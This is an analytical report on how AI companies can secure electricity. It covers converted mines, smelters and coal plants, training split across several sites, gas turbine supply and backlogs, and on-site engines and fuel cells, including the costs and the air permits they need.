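Riot's other site, Corsicana, had 1 GW of approved power but too little land for a campus of that size. At Rockdale, Riot didn't own the land under its mine. Riot says these two problems kept it from leasing to good tenants on any scale, and it spent much of 2025 buying land to fix them. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (Yam News) reported in *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約* (2026) that Riot leased 910 MW of IT power at Corsicana to an unnamed AI lab in November 2026. Riot estimates that construction will cost about $6 million per megawatt, since it has to put up new buildings. It promises to hand over 400 MW of powered premises by September 2027 and the rest by July 2028, but the chips may start running later.

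A miner already holds the contract with its utility, so it can turn off its own machines and rent the site to an AI company without transferring any rights. Total demand on the grid barely changes, except in the peak hours when the mine used to shut down and an AI tenant would rather keep running.

### Taking over a smelter's connection

Century Aluminum's smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, drew about 480 MW around the clock until it closed in 2022. TeraWulf, a company that started in bitcoin mining, bought the site in February 2026 and leased it to Anthropic five months later. Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf's $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* gives the full purchase price as about $302 million, including a minority stake for Century. That is roughly $630,000 per megawatt of grid connection.

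Owning the smelter site did not give TeraWulf the right to draw power, so it had to sign a new contract with Kenergy, the local utility, and Big Rivers, the cooperative that owns the lines, according to its filing to the state (TeraWulf, 2026). The contract allows up to 482 MW through the same five 161,000-volt circuits that served the smelter. It also keeps the site on the list of loads that Big Rivers and Kenergy have registered with MISO, the regional grid operator. Staying on that list probably spared the project a long study. The Kentucky Public Service Commission received the contract on April 14 and approved it on August 21 (*View Case Filings for: 2026-00115*, 2026).

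Other customers have had four years to absorb the electricity the smelter once used. Big Rivers will buy the data center's energy and accredited capacity on MISO's market rather than supply it from its own power plants. TeraWulf will pay the full cost, as well as the cost of any new grid equipment. In a severe shortage, Big Rivers can cut off the data center before its rural customers. The deal therefore gives the data center a grid connection, but the region still has to find another 482 MW of generation.

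TeraWulf is demolishing the plant but reusing the land, power lines, substation and authorization to withdraw water. It expects the data center to cost $9.5 million to $10 million per megawatt, excluding servers. That isn't far below the 2025 average of $11.7 million for new US data centers, a real-estate firm's figure cited in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* The first capacity is due in the second half of 2027 and all 401 MW of IT power by early 2028, about two years after the purchase.

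### Retired power plants

TeraWulf has also reused a retired coal plant at its Lake Mariner campus in New York. The campus still has two 345,000-volt lines and parts of the plant's substation, and TeraWulf expects the site to support up to 750 MW, according to Data Center Frontier. Nearly everything between the substation and the chips is new, including more than $290 million of battery systems, liquid cooling and monitoring equipment from two suppliers.

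The lines sized to carry a power plant's output can also bring power to the site, but the plant's right to inject power into the grid does not include a right to draw it. The utility has to study the data center as a new load, because its power must come from somewhere else. The old injection rights are mainly useful to someone who wants to build a new power plant there. In PJM's region, they lapse a year after the old plant closes unless the owner applies to reuse them.

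Closing a power plant also reduces supply. If a 700 MW data center replaces a 700 MW coal plant, the region needs another 1,400 MW, half to replace the plant's output and half to run the data center. These sites are most useful where other plants nearby have spare capacity, or where the buyer can generate its own power with gas from an old pipeline.

### How many gigawatts are there?

The real-estate association CARNM notes that there is no exact count of mines that could convert. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity. The top of that range is about 10 GW running constantly. Mining has grown since, but many sites are small or remote, so 5 to 10 GW is a reasonable guess at what AI companies could use. Developers' figures are often higher because they include power the mine never had. For example,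 Core Scientific plans a 1.5 GW campus at Pecos, Texas, but only 300 MW of that is repurposed mining power (Stephanie, *Core Scientific shifts Bitcoin mining site toward 1.5GW AI data center plan*).

Smelters offer less capacity. US companies ran 23 smelters in 2000 and four by late 2024, according to Sierra Club's *How a Massive "Green Smelter" Could Kick-Start Kentucky's Clean Energy Economy*. Alcoa has been trying to sell ten former smelter sites and in April 2026 was close to selling one in New York to a bitcoin miner, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026). If those ten sites and Hawesville each drew 200 to 480 MW, together they drew about 2 to 5 GW. Some may have lost their grid connections since closing.

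Retired coal plants are the largest source and the hardest to estimate. The United States has closed very roughly 140 GW of coal capacity since 2011, but gas plants, solar farms and batteries have taken over many of the grid connections. Perhaps 10 to 30 GW could serve data centers, though little evidence supports that range.

| Source | Plausible supply | Share of US additions in 2026 (21 GW) | Share of US additions in 2030 (84 GW) |
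|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mines | 5–10 GW | 24–48% | 6–12% |
| Smelters | 2–5 GW | 10–24% | 2–6% |
| Retired coal plants | 10–30 GW | 48–143% | 12–36% |
| Total | 17–45 GW | 81–214% | 20–54% |

The additions come from SemiAnalysis's forecast, which presumably already includes many conversions. The whole supply would last between ten months and a little over two years at the 2026 pace of additions, and two to six months at the 2030 pace.

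Once these sites are taken, few more are likely to become available. A miner who wants another site now faces the same queue as everyone else, and few smelters are left to close. Coal plants will keep retiring, but a power shortage gives their owners a reason to keep them running. In a takeoff, AI companies could get more sites by paying working factories to shut. A smelter that draws 480 MW sells about $1 billion of aluminum a year, while the same power could bring an AI company about $10 billion a year, even if a gigawatt of computing earns only $25 billion. Governments that want domestic metal might well object to the closures.

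### Training across scattered sites

Most of these sites are too small to host the largest training runs alone. Their size matters little for serving customers or running AI systems that do research, because separate copies of a model can work at separate sites. Training is harder to split across sites because thousands of chips have to keep updating the same model.

The simplest way to spread training across sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of data. It calculates how the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change, exchanges the result with the other sites, and applies the combined update before starting the next batch. If a site has to use less power, the operator can give it a smaller share of the data, so this method suits places like Hawesville that must cut their power use first in an emergency.

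In October 2025 Epoch AI sketched a 10 GW training run of this kind. It speaks of about a dozen sites, but its worked example uses 23, each beside an existing gas plant in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 MW to spare. A 4,800 km fiber network joins them. The imagined run trains a model with 72 trillion parameters for 100 days and updates it about 1.8 million times, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each update. Epoch wanted the exchange between sites to add no more than 5% to that, or about a quarter of a second:

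exchange time ≈ signal delay + data ÷ bandwidth ≈ 0.024 s + 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 0.22 s

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. The run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

The power supply is the weaker part of the illustration. Epoch counts a plant's capacity as spare if it sits idle for most of the year. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could generate because it runs only at peak times, when the grid needs it. PJM is already short of accredited capacity, so the data centers would have to cut back at the peak or bring their own supply. Epoch itself doubts that these particular plants could provide so much.

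Epoch still expected developers to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt first, and to spread training across sites mainly for runs above 10 GW. Long links between sites can fail, and they complicate the software. Each site needs its own permits, and the fiber needs permits in each state it crosses. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need much more communication between chips. So far, developers have kept building larger single sites, roughly as Epoch expected.

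Companies have also begun to link sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a model trained at several locations under one company's control, and Nvidia has tested training a model between two data centers 1,000 km apart. If power at large campuses runs short during a takeoff, companies could therefore turn to scattered sites fairly quickly, as long as fiber between them is already installed, because ordinary internet connections are far too slow for a training run of this size.

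### Signs that a site will not convert

A buyer should first ask who holds the right to draw power and how much power the existing lines can deliver. Trouble is likely if the seller only leases the land or if the utility has promised the lines to someone else. It is also likely if the advertised capacity is several times what the old user drew, because the extra megawatts then depend on grid upgrades that may be years away. A mine whose contract gave it cheap power in exchange for shutting down at every peak in demand may not be able to offer a tenant a firmer supply.

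Riot says switchgear, transformers and power distribution equipment are among the scarcest parts of a data center, and it credits its own switchgear factory for some of its speed at Rockdale. A miner with neither its own factory nor equipment orders with delivery dates will probably be late, even if it has a good substation.

Local opposition can stop a project even on old industrial land. Residents spoke against the Hawesville project at a public hearing, and other Kentucky communities have passed moratoriums on data centers, according to WEKU's *KY utility regulator OKs electricity contract for TeraWulf's Hancock County data center* (2026). TeraWulf held its first public meeting 22 days after announcing the purchase and had a tenant within five months. Power is so scarce that a site that has had it for years but still has no tenant probably has a defect that other buyers have already found.

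## Building large gas-fired plants

A converted smelter or bitcoin mine comes with a grid connection, but someone still has to generate the electricity. For power that is available at any hour, US utilities and AI companies mostly turn to natural gas. The largest gas plants use heavy-duty gas turbines, which can generate up to several hundred megawatts each. GE Vernova of the US, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan make most of those sold outside China. A customer who orders a large turbine from them now will probably receive it around 2030 or 2031, so buyers already in the queue will own most of the large plants that open before then.

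### How the plant works

At the front of a gas turbine, rows of spinning blades draw in air and compress it to about 20 times normal pressure. Fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas expands through more rows of blades, which turn the shaft. The compressor uses more than half the power these blades extract, and the generator gets the rest. The exhaust leaves at around 600 °C.

A combined-cycle plant uses that exhaust to boil water and runs a second turbine on the steam. Power Magazine's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* describes a mid-sized Italian turbine that produces 78 MW alone, at 36.9% efficiency, and 120 MW in its smallest combined-cycle version. If that version pairs one gas turbine with one steam turbine, the steam adds 42 MW without more fuel and raises efficiency to about 57%. The largest models exceed 60% in combined-cycle plants.

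The fuel savings from adding the steam side hardly matter to an AI company. They come to a little over $100 million for 1 GW running all year, with gas at $4 per million British thermal units. The extra output matters more, because gas turbines are scarce and the steam side provides 50% more power for each one. But the steam side takes longer to build, so a buyer in a hurry may run the gas turbines alone at first.

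### How a hot-section blade is made

In the newest turbines, burning gas flows past the blades at a couple of hundred degrees above their melting point. The blades survive because a ceramic coating insulates them and cooler air from the compressor runs through channels inside them and out of small holes. Spinning also pulls each blade outward with many tons of force. Hot metal slowly stretches under such a load, and cracks tend to start at the boundaries between its crystals, so the most heavily stressed blades are each made as a single crystal.

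A foundry makes one roughly like this:

1. Workers mold a thin ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels and fire it in a kiln.
2. They place the core in a metal mold and inject wax around it, which gives the wax the outer shape of the blade.
3. They dip the wax in liquid ceramic and cover it with ceramic grit, again and again, letting each layer dry. Building up the shell takes days.
4. They melt out the wax and fire the shell, leaving a blade-shaped gap between the shell and the core.
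5. In a vacuum furnace, they pour in molten nickel alloy and slowly lower the mold out of the hot zone, so the metal solidifies from the bottom up. Many crystals begin to grow, but a narrow spiral passage lets only one through, and it fills the whole blade.
6. They break off the shell, dissolve the core with a hot caustic solution and heat-treat the metal. X-rays and chemical etching then reveal stray crystals, leftover core and thin walls.
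7. Machinists grind the root, which locks the blade into the rotor, and drill the cooling holes with lasers or electric sparks.
8. Another team adds a metal layer that resists corrosion and a ceramic layer that resists heat. Inspectors check the dimensions and measure the airflow through the holes.

A core that shifts by a fraction of a millimeter can ruin a blade, and so can one stray crystal. If each of the eight steps succeeded 95% of the time, a third of the blades would still be scrap. Blades for large power plants are several times as long as those for jet engines, so they are harder to cool evenly and more likely to have defects. Partly for this reason, many blades have long parallel crystals instead of a single crystal, and the cooler rows use ordinary castings.

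### Why casting capacity grows slowly

Few firms can make these parts at a profit. Two American companies, Howmet Aerospace and Precision Castparts, dominate the business. Much of their know-how consists of unpublished furnace settings and core recipes that they have refined over decades. A newcomer also needs the turbine maker to approve each part, which involves making trial castings, cutting some of them up and sometimes running some in a turbine. Approval can easily take a year after the furnaces are ready, and a turbine maker that accepts a bad batch risks wrecking machines worth tens of millions of dollars.

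GE Vernova will have installed about 400 new machine tools in its gas turbine factories by the end of 2026, but it doesn't expect to reach its next level of output until 2028. GE Vernova (2025) told investors that the supplies for those machines would take longer to arrive. GE Vernova (2026) now expects the extra castings and forgings (large parts pressed into shape, such as rotor disks) during 2027. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said in August 2026 that castings and forgings had been a major concern six to nine months earlier. He reported substantial progress but expected several more quarters of "teething pains."

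Turbine makers also compete for castings with jet-engine makers, who use the same foundries. Jet-engine makers have years of orders for new planes and need replacement blades for the engines already flying. A foundry with a spare furnace can choose among these customers, and it may prefer one that will still be buying in 20 years.

Overhauls of existing power plants also use hot-section parts that could have gone into new turbines. GE Vernova has 130 of its largest and most efficient turbines, the HA series, in operation and another 195 under contract. Each needs a major overhaul about every four years if it runs constantly, which means about 33 overhauls a year for the present fleet and 81 once all 325 are running. GE Vernova assumes that overhauls will absorb some of its new capacity by the mid-2030s. Siemens Energy is expanding its production of ceramic cores and castings in Tampa, but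 Bruch said the vast majority of those parts would go to the service fleet.

In an emergency, owners could postpone overhauls and release parts for new turbines. That would speed up some deliveries but risk breakdowns in plants the grid already depends on.

### What the makers have sold and plan to build

At the end of June 2026, four gas turbine makers had at least 157.6 GW of firm orders combined, or about 247 GW including slot reservations, according to Power Magazine. GE Vernova's total rose from 116 to 122 GW by the end of September, and the company expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year (GE Vernova, 2026).

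| Maker | Firm orders, June 2026 | Slot reservations, June 2026 | Recent output | Expansion plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW | 63 GW | 20 GW a year since the third quarter of 2026 | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 26 GW | 15–16 GW in fiscal 2026 | Large turbines from 35 a year to over 50 by fiscal 2028, mid-sized from 80 to 100 |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW (80 large turbines) | Not disclosed | About 2 GW of large turbines in April–June 2026 | 30% more by fiscal 2028, perhaps another 50% later |
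| Ansaldo | 0.6 GW (one US order) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | More workers and machines in Genoa, 2026–2027 |

Mitsubishi's output is an estimate based on its backlog, which rose from 33 to 35 GW in a quarter when the company booked 4 GW of new orders, so about 2 GW must have left the backlog. GE Vernova's figures include aeroderivative turbines, which are smaller and quicker to install.

Most of this growth comes from existing factories. Workers at Mitsubishi's main plant in Takasago used to assemble turbines in the sequence customers ordered them, which meant changing models constantly. Now they build five to ten of one model in a row. GE Vernova negotiated a labor contract that allows normal weekend shifts, and it hired workers a year before it needed them so they could train beside experienced staff. It also plans to make 2 GW a year of an older 90 MW model at its factory in Belfort,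 France. That model burns more fuel, but the company has built more than 1,000 of them and knows they are reliable. Siemens Energy will resume making gas turbines in Charlotte, North Carolina.

If the plans succeed, GE Vernova will produce about 30 GW in 2030. Siemens Energy would produce around 22 GW if its output grows in line with its unit targets, and Mitsubishi might manage 10 to 15 GW. The three companies would then supply roughly 65 GW a year worldwide. Bruch expects about half of global demand to come from the United States, or around 33 GW a year for all American customers. SemiAnalysis expects new US data centers alone to need 84 GW in 2030. Large gas turbines could therefore meet well under half of that need, even if every turbine delivered to the United States went to data centers.

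### The GE Vernova queue, year by year

GE Vernova had 83 GW under contract at the end of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2026). It signed another 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Since 122 GW remained under contract after those nine months, it must have shipped about 13 GW, which fits its forecast that it would ship in the high teens of gigawatts over the full year.

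The table shows how quickly the company would work through those 122 GW at its planned output. The company has given no figure for 2029, so the 27 GW in the table is an assumption, halfway between the 2028 and 2030 figures.

| Period | Planned output | Left of the 122 GW afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2026 | 5 GW | 117 GW |
| 2027 | 20 GW | 97 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 73 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW (assumed) | 46 GW |
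| 2030 | 30 GW | 16 GW |
| 2031 | 30 GW | 0, with 14 GW unsold |

The existing contracts fill every year through 2030 and a little over half of 2031. To reach 130 GW by New Year after shipping 5 GW, the company has to sign about 13 GW more, which would take nearly all the rest of 2031. In July it said only that more than half of 2031 would be under contract by then. Either that statement was cautious, or some customers have chosen dates after 2031 and a few earlier slots are still open, which would be consistent with "mostly sold out" through 2030. A buyer should ask about open slots but can't count on finding a gigawatt's worth.

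Only about 20% of the turbine capacity under contract in July was for data centers. The rest was for traditional customers such as utilities, some of which are also building for data centers. AI companies that wanted more turbines before 2031 would mostly have to get them from these customers.

### From order to operation

A developer usually begins by finding a site, arranging a gas supply and applying for an air permit, and meanwhile pays to reserve a turbine production slot. The reservation becomes a firm order once the project looks certain enough. Crews pour the foundations before the turbine arrives. They install and align the turbine and its generator, assemble a boiler several stories high, and connect the steam turbine, condenser and pipes. They blow steam through the pipes to clear out debris, fire the gas turbine for the first time, and spend weeks tuning it and testing its emissions.

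For a heavy-duty turbine, the work after shipment can take another 18 months, according to Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive. An aeroderivative might need only six. Adding 18 months to the makers' delivery dates gives:

| Buyer | Turbine ships | Plant opens |
|---|---|---|
| Already holds a slot for mid-2027 | Mid-2027 | End of 2028 |
| Orders from Siemens Energy in early 2027 | Early 2030 or later | Mid-2031 or later |
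| In talks with Mitsubishi in August 2026 | 2030 or 2031 | Mid-2031 to mid-2033 |
| Signs for one of GE Vernova's last 2031 slots | 2031 | Mid-2032 to mid-2033 |

The Siemens Energy row assumes a three-year wait, the low end of what the company's executives described in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026). If the design includes a separate exhaust stack, a developer can run the gas turbines alone while crews finish the steam side, which makes about two-thirds of the power available several months earlier.

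Delays on the site can waste an early turbine delivery slot, because a turbine that arrives before the gas pipeline is ready has to be stored. The pipeline may need its own permits and compressors, and few construction firms have built a large gas plant recently. Strazik has said that some customers are still securing builders for the early 2030s.

A large plant is also poorly suited to an off-grid campus. If two 500 MW units supply 1 GW of load, losing one halves the power, and a full spare means 50% more machines. Most large turbines will therefore serve campuses that also have a grid connection or are big enough to share one spare among many units.

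### What a gigawatt costs

In 2021 US government forecasters estimated that a combined-cycle plant cost about $1,000 per kilowatt to build. By 2025 American utilities were reporting $2,000 to $2,500 for new projects. General inflation explains only a small part of the increase. Turbines and other equipment have become more expensive, and builders charge more because they are busy.

Prices kept rising in 2026. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt on gas equipment orders to be nearly 50% higher than in 2025. Part of the increase comes from customers ordering more aeroderivatives and steam equipment, so the price of an identical turbine has risen less. If the turbine maker's equipment accounts for a third of the cost of a plant at $2,400 per kilowatt, a full 50% increase in its price would bring the total to $2,800 per kilowatt. For a plant ordered now, it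 seems reasonable to plan on around $2,500 to $3,000 per kilowatt, or up to $3 billion for a gigawatt.

Even the high figure is small compared with the $15 billion that an AI company could forgo if a gigawatt of computing were delayed by a year. That cost is a much bigger problem for a utility, which has to recover it from households over decades. As prices rise, AI companies can stay in the queue longer than other buyers, and some utilities will drop out.

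### Why the makers expand cautiously

In the late 1990s, deregulation in the United States allowed independent companies to build power plants and sell into open markets. They ordered gas turbines by the dozen, often without a long-term customer for the electricity. Developers added roughly 200 GW of gas capacity in the first half of the 2000s, including more than 50 GW in 2002 alone. Orders had already collapsed by then. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, lenders stopped financing its competitors, and buyers canceled turbines or left them in storage. Many of the new plants ran for only a few hours a day, and several of their owners went bankrupt.

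Demand for large turbines fell again shortly after General Electric (GE) bought most of the French company Alstom's power business in 2015. GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power division in 2017 and wrote off about $22 billion the next year. Siemens also cut thousands of jobs.

Today's executives remember both episodes, and their forecasts give them another reason to hold back. Mitsubishi estimates that customers worldwide ordered 96 GW of gas turbines for power generation in 2025 and expects orders to average about 70 GW a year over the next five years. If that is right, the roughly 65 GW a year that the three big makers could produce by 2030 would nearly meet demand. Bruch puts the market for turbines above 10 MW at 110 to 120 GW a year but sees no reason to change Siemens Energy's expansion plan. Strazik expects supply and demand for heavy-duty turbines to be well balanced for five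 or six years.

These forecasts also suit the companies, because scarcity raises prices. Lack of money isn't holding them back. GE Vernova spent a combined $1.4 billion on research and investment in the first half of 2026 and returned about $4 billion to shareholders. In October its board doubled the authorization for share buybacks to $20 billion. Siemens Energy announced up to €9 billion of additional buybacks in November, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026).

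Still, turbine makers respond to demand. On the July call, an analyst recalled GE Vernova saying that it might expand if contracts exceeded five years of output. Contracts now cover about six years, and the company has added the 30 GW target. Customer deposits are paying for the work. The expansion is also safer because the company will need spare parts in the 2030s, so the factory machines will have work even if new orders stop.

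AI companies could take on more of the risk by committing to buy turbines years ahead. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova was discussing minimum volumes for 2031 to 2035 with large cloud companies and hoped to sign at least two such agreements in 2026. A buyer could go further and pay for a foundry. But GE Vernova's expansion took about two years from installing machines to reaching the higher output, so a foundry financed in early 2027 would be unlikely to add many turbines before 2029 or 2030.

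### How much of the queue is speculation?

More than half of the 116 GW that GE Vernova had under contract in June was reservations for production slots. A developer can reserve a slot before it has a gas pipeline, a builder or a tenant. When prices rise quickly, the slot becomes valuable because the developer can sell it to someone who would otherwise wait until 2031. Buyers therefore have a reason to reserve more than they need, just as developers request grid connections for one project from several utilities.

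Turbines are sometimes resold. For years after the bust of the early 2000s, brokers sold unused turbines from canceled projects. In 2025 Fermi America, which is developing a very large campus near Amarillo, Texas, obtained six Siemens turbines by buying the firm that owned them. Buyers can also plan for resale from the start. Strazik has described cloud companies committing to a volume of turbines first and deciding later where they go and who operates them. No public register records these transfers, so individual deals show that a resale market exists but not how much of the queue is speculative.

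The makers reply that they screen their customers. Strazik says GE Vernova doesn't count a turbine as a firm order until the project has a credible schedule, including for the pipeline and the construction firm. The company has contracts with about 100 customers in 26 countries. Siemens Energy says conventional power companies hold the largest share of its backlog, and Mitsubishi says it is being selective about projects. Buyers have also paid deposits. These are good reasons to trust the firm orders but weaker reasons to trust the reservations, which come before most of the screening. Deposits also didn't prevent the cancellations of the early 2000s.

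Even if many reservations are speculative, cancellations would shorten the queue only modestly. Losing a quarter of GE Vernova's 63 GW of reservations would free about 16 GW, or half a year of production at the 2030 rate. Losing half would free about a year of production, and a new customer would then get a turbine in 2030 instead of 2031. A collapse on the scale of 2001 would free far more, but it would probably happen only if demand from AI had collapsed too.

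In a takeoff, resale would mainly move turbines to whoever could use them soonest. An AI company could offer a utility several times what the utility paid for a 2028 delivery slot, and the utility might accept if its own project was late. The AI company would get its turbine two or three years sooner, but the total number of turbines would stay the same.

### New suppliers

High prices and long waits have drawn other manufacturers to the United States. Ansaldo Energia of Italy is returning after more than 30 years. Pacifico Energy, a developer building private power systems for data centers in Texas, has ordered eight of Ansaldo's 78 MW turbines, and the first should arrive in 2027. Pacifico has a permit for up to 7.65 GW of generation at one of its sites, GW Ranch, and says it could have 1 GW installed there in 2028 and more than 5 GW by 2031. Ansaldo hasn't said which project its turbines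 are for.

Doosan Enerbility of South Korea has moved faster. It won its first US order, for two 380 MW turbines, in October 2025. A year later, according to a ServerNews headline, it was ahead of Siemens Energy in the number of gas turbine orders from US customers.

The eight Ansaldo turbines total 624 MW, about as much as GE Vernova now produces in 11 days. Ansaldo's revenue in 2025 was only €1.2 billion, and its customers will want to know that it can supply parts and repair crews in Texas for 20 years. Its turbine has a decent record, with more than 70 units installed and over 4 million operating hours. Bruch expects more companies to enter the market for mid-sized turbines but regards this as a temporary response to unusual demand. New suppliers will also need hot-section castings, and if they buy them from the foundries that supply the established makers, some of their turbines will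 replace ones those makers would have built.

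## Generating power on site with small turbines, engines and fuel cells

A company that can't wait until 2031 for a heavy-duty turbine can put many smaller machines beside its data center instead. Aeroderivative turbines, reciprocating engines and fuel cells all run on natural gas, and a well-prepared buyer can often have hundreds of megawatts running within one to three years. But the buyer then has to do work that a utility normally does, such as keeping spare generators and holding the frequency steady.

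### Three kinds of machine

An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator. It can reach full power in five to eight minutes, and smaller models travel on trailers. Some firms build them from used aircraft engines. FTAI Power, for example, converts an engine from older Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s into a 25 MW unit. These conversions avoid much of the casting shortage because they reuse blades that foundries cast years ago, but airlines want the same engines for spare parts.

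A reciprocating engine works much like a car engine. Gas burns in a cylinder and pushes a piston, which turns a crankshaft and a generator. High-speed engines produce about 0.5 to 4.5 MW each and often arrive in containers. Medium-speed engines produce 5 to 20 MW and burn less fuel per kilowatt-hour, but they need heavier foundations and usually a building.

A solid-oxide fuel cell generates electricity from fuel without a flame. Air passes along one side of a thin ceramic sheet at around 800 °C, and fuel passes along the other. Oxygen from the air picks up electrons, crosses the ceramic as ions and reacts with the fuel. The reaction releases the electrons, which return to the air side through a wire as direct current. The cell still emits carbon dioxide, but without a flame, very little of the nitrogen in the air turns into nitrogen oxides (NOx), the pollutants that cause most permitting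 problems for gas plants.

The cost, efficiency and lead-time ranges below are rough, and quotes can change within months.

| | Aeroderivative turbine | Reciprocating engine | Solid-oxide fuel cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit size | 30–115 MW (some conversions are smaller) | 0.5–20 MW | About 0.3 MW, in large banks |
| Efficiency | 35–42% | 40–50% | 50–60%, falling with age |
| Installed cost per kilowatt | $1,500–2,500 | $1,500–2,500 | $3,000–4,000 |
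| Lead time | 2–4 years or more, sometimes less for conversions | 1–2.5 years | Under a year for small orders |
| Installation | About 6 months | 6–12 months for a first block | Weeks to months per bank |
| NOx | Low with a catalyst in the exhaust | Low with a catalyst | Very low |
| Upkeep | Hot-section work about every 25,000 hours | Cylinder-head work at about 20,000 hours, major overhaul at 60,000–80,000 | New cell stacks about every 5 years |

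Fuel savings alone don't justify the price of fuel cells. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units, a gigawatt of fuel cells running all year would use about $100 million less gas than a gigawatt of aeroderivative turbines. But the fuel cells would cost at least $1 billion more to install, at the midpoints of these ranges. Companies buy them mainly because they are easier to permit and quick to install.

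### How much is on order

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm behind-the-meter orders, and they expected 3 GW of US IT capacity to be running on such power by the end of 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the orders include spare units and capacity for cooling and losses. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has about 1.5 MW of generators for each megawatt of IT power, and Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico plans about 1.9 MW. At those ratios, 75 GW of equipment would support 40 to 50 GW of IT power, and the 3 GW expected by the end of 2026 is well under a tenth of that.

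The forecast for later years is growth of at least 100% a year. Doubling every year from 3 GW would give 24 GW of IT power by the end of 2029, about half of what the existing orders could support. Unless growth is much faster than that, the orders are therefore better evidence about capacity in 2029 and 2030 than in 2027.

AI companies have increasingly turned to engines because utilities are less interested in them than in turbines. INNIO, the maker of Jenbacher engines, expects to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. These companies can expand faster than turbine makers partly because their engines don't need single-crystal blades, though the engines still need large crankshafts, turbochargers and generators. If INNIO's output grows by the same percentage each year, it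 will make about 34 GW of engines from 2026 through 2030 for all customers worldwide. Ontiveros and colleagues expect data centers alone to need over 50 GW of on-site equipment a year by 2029, so even INNIO's 2030 output would meet at most a fifth of that need.

Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with off-grid data-center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. Anthropic and Meta have each signed deals for 300 to 500 MW with Enchanted Rock, whose half-megawatt generators use a V12 engine derived from a truck engine. Fuel-cell orders are far more concentrated. Bloom Energy has 3.8 GW of orders in the same count. Three projects, for Oracle, Google and Nebius, would make up nearly all of that if the count includes them in full.

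In the clearest public example of a resold turbine slot, the buyer paid 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included.

### Financing the plant

Off-grid developers need to put down deposits on equipment, often before a tenant has signed. These deposits total far more than the few million dollars that could once secure a site for a developer who wanted a grid connection.

Specialist power companies now do part of this job. VoltaGrid, for instance, owns and runs the generators and sells electricity under long-term contracts that guarantee capacity and uptime. But an AI company that signs separate contracts for the building and the power can end up paying rent on a building without power if the power plant is late, or paying for idle generators if the building is late.

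Contract length also depends on what happens when grid power arrives. Many on-site plants serve as bridge power for a few years, after which their generators become backup or move to another site. Meta has designed its Ohio campus never to connect to the regional grid, so its power plant has to recover its cost there.

### Why 250 MW matters to an air permit

US regulators classify a plant by its potential to emit, the tons of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full power all year. For a plant of simple turbines or engines in an area with clean enough air, the main federal limit is 250 tons a year of any one pollutant. A plant above the limit needs a major-source permit, which requires the developer to install the best available pollution controls, model the effect on local air, usually supply a year of air measurements, and go through public comment. Regulators must decide within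 a year of receiving a complete application, but preparing the application takes time too.

Holbrook and colleagues use an illustrative NOx rate of 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour, after treatment of the exhaust. A 250 MW plant would then emit:

250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g/kWh = 219 million grams ≈ 241 US tons a year

The plant would reach the 250-ton emissions limit at about 259 MW. At the same emission rate, a 1 GW plant would emit about 966 tons, so it would need to cut that rate to 0.026 g/kWh to stay below the limit.

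The limit can be much lower where the air already fails federal standards. It is 100 tons in Phoenix and Northern Virginia and 25 tons in Dallas and Houston. At the same emission rate, a Dallas plant would reach 25 tons at 26 MW. A plant above the limit would also have to pay for emission cuts elsewhere in the area.

Developers can avoid the longer review by accepting an enforceable cap on fuel or running hours, splitting the project into phases, or choosing cleaner equipment. But a cap is little use to a data center that runs all day, and regulators may count the phases as one plant. Portable piston engines can avoid a permit if they stay for less than 12 months, but federal standards cover any turbine that burns at least 10 million British thermal units an hour, enough to generate only about 1 MW of electricity.

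Fuel cells usually stay below the limits but still need permits. A proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas got its authorization in 26 days for a $900 fee, though that doesn't show whether the project has a tenant, equipment or gas. In Ohio, the city of Hilliard appealed the air permit for a 73 MW fuel-cell plant at an Amazon site.

### The gas contract

A plant needs a supply of gas and pipeline capacity to deliver it. A firm transportation contract reserves that capacity and sets the most gas the plant can take in a day, the points where gas enters and leaves the pipeline, and sometimes a minimum delivery pressure. Interruptible service is cheaper, but the pipeline company can cut it off when capacity runs short, typically in very cold weather.

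Trucks can fuel the first engines at a site, but a gigawatt of engines needs a gas pipeline. At the planned Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas, a contract for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day is enough for about 750 MW of engines. At that rate, a gigawatt would need about 200 million. A truck trailer of compressed gas holds very roughly 400,000 cubic feet, so supplying a gigawatt by road would take around 500 deliveries a day.

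A developer's gas contract is also a good test of its claims. Nexus Hubbard has applied for a permit for 5,230 MW of generators, seven times the capacity its known gas contract could fuel. The developer may sign more contracts later, or it may have requested a large permit to keep its options open.

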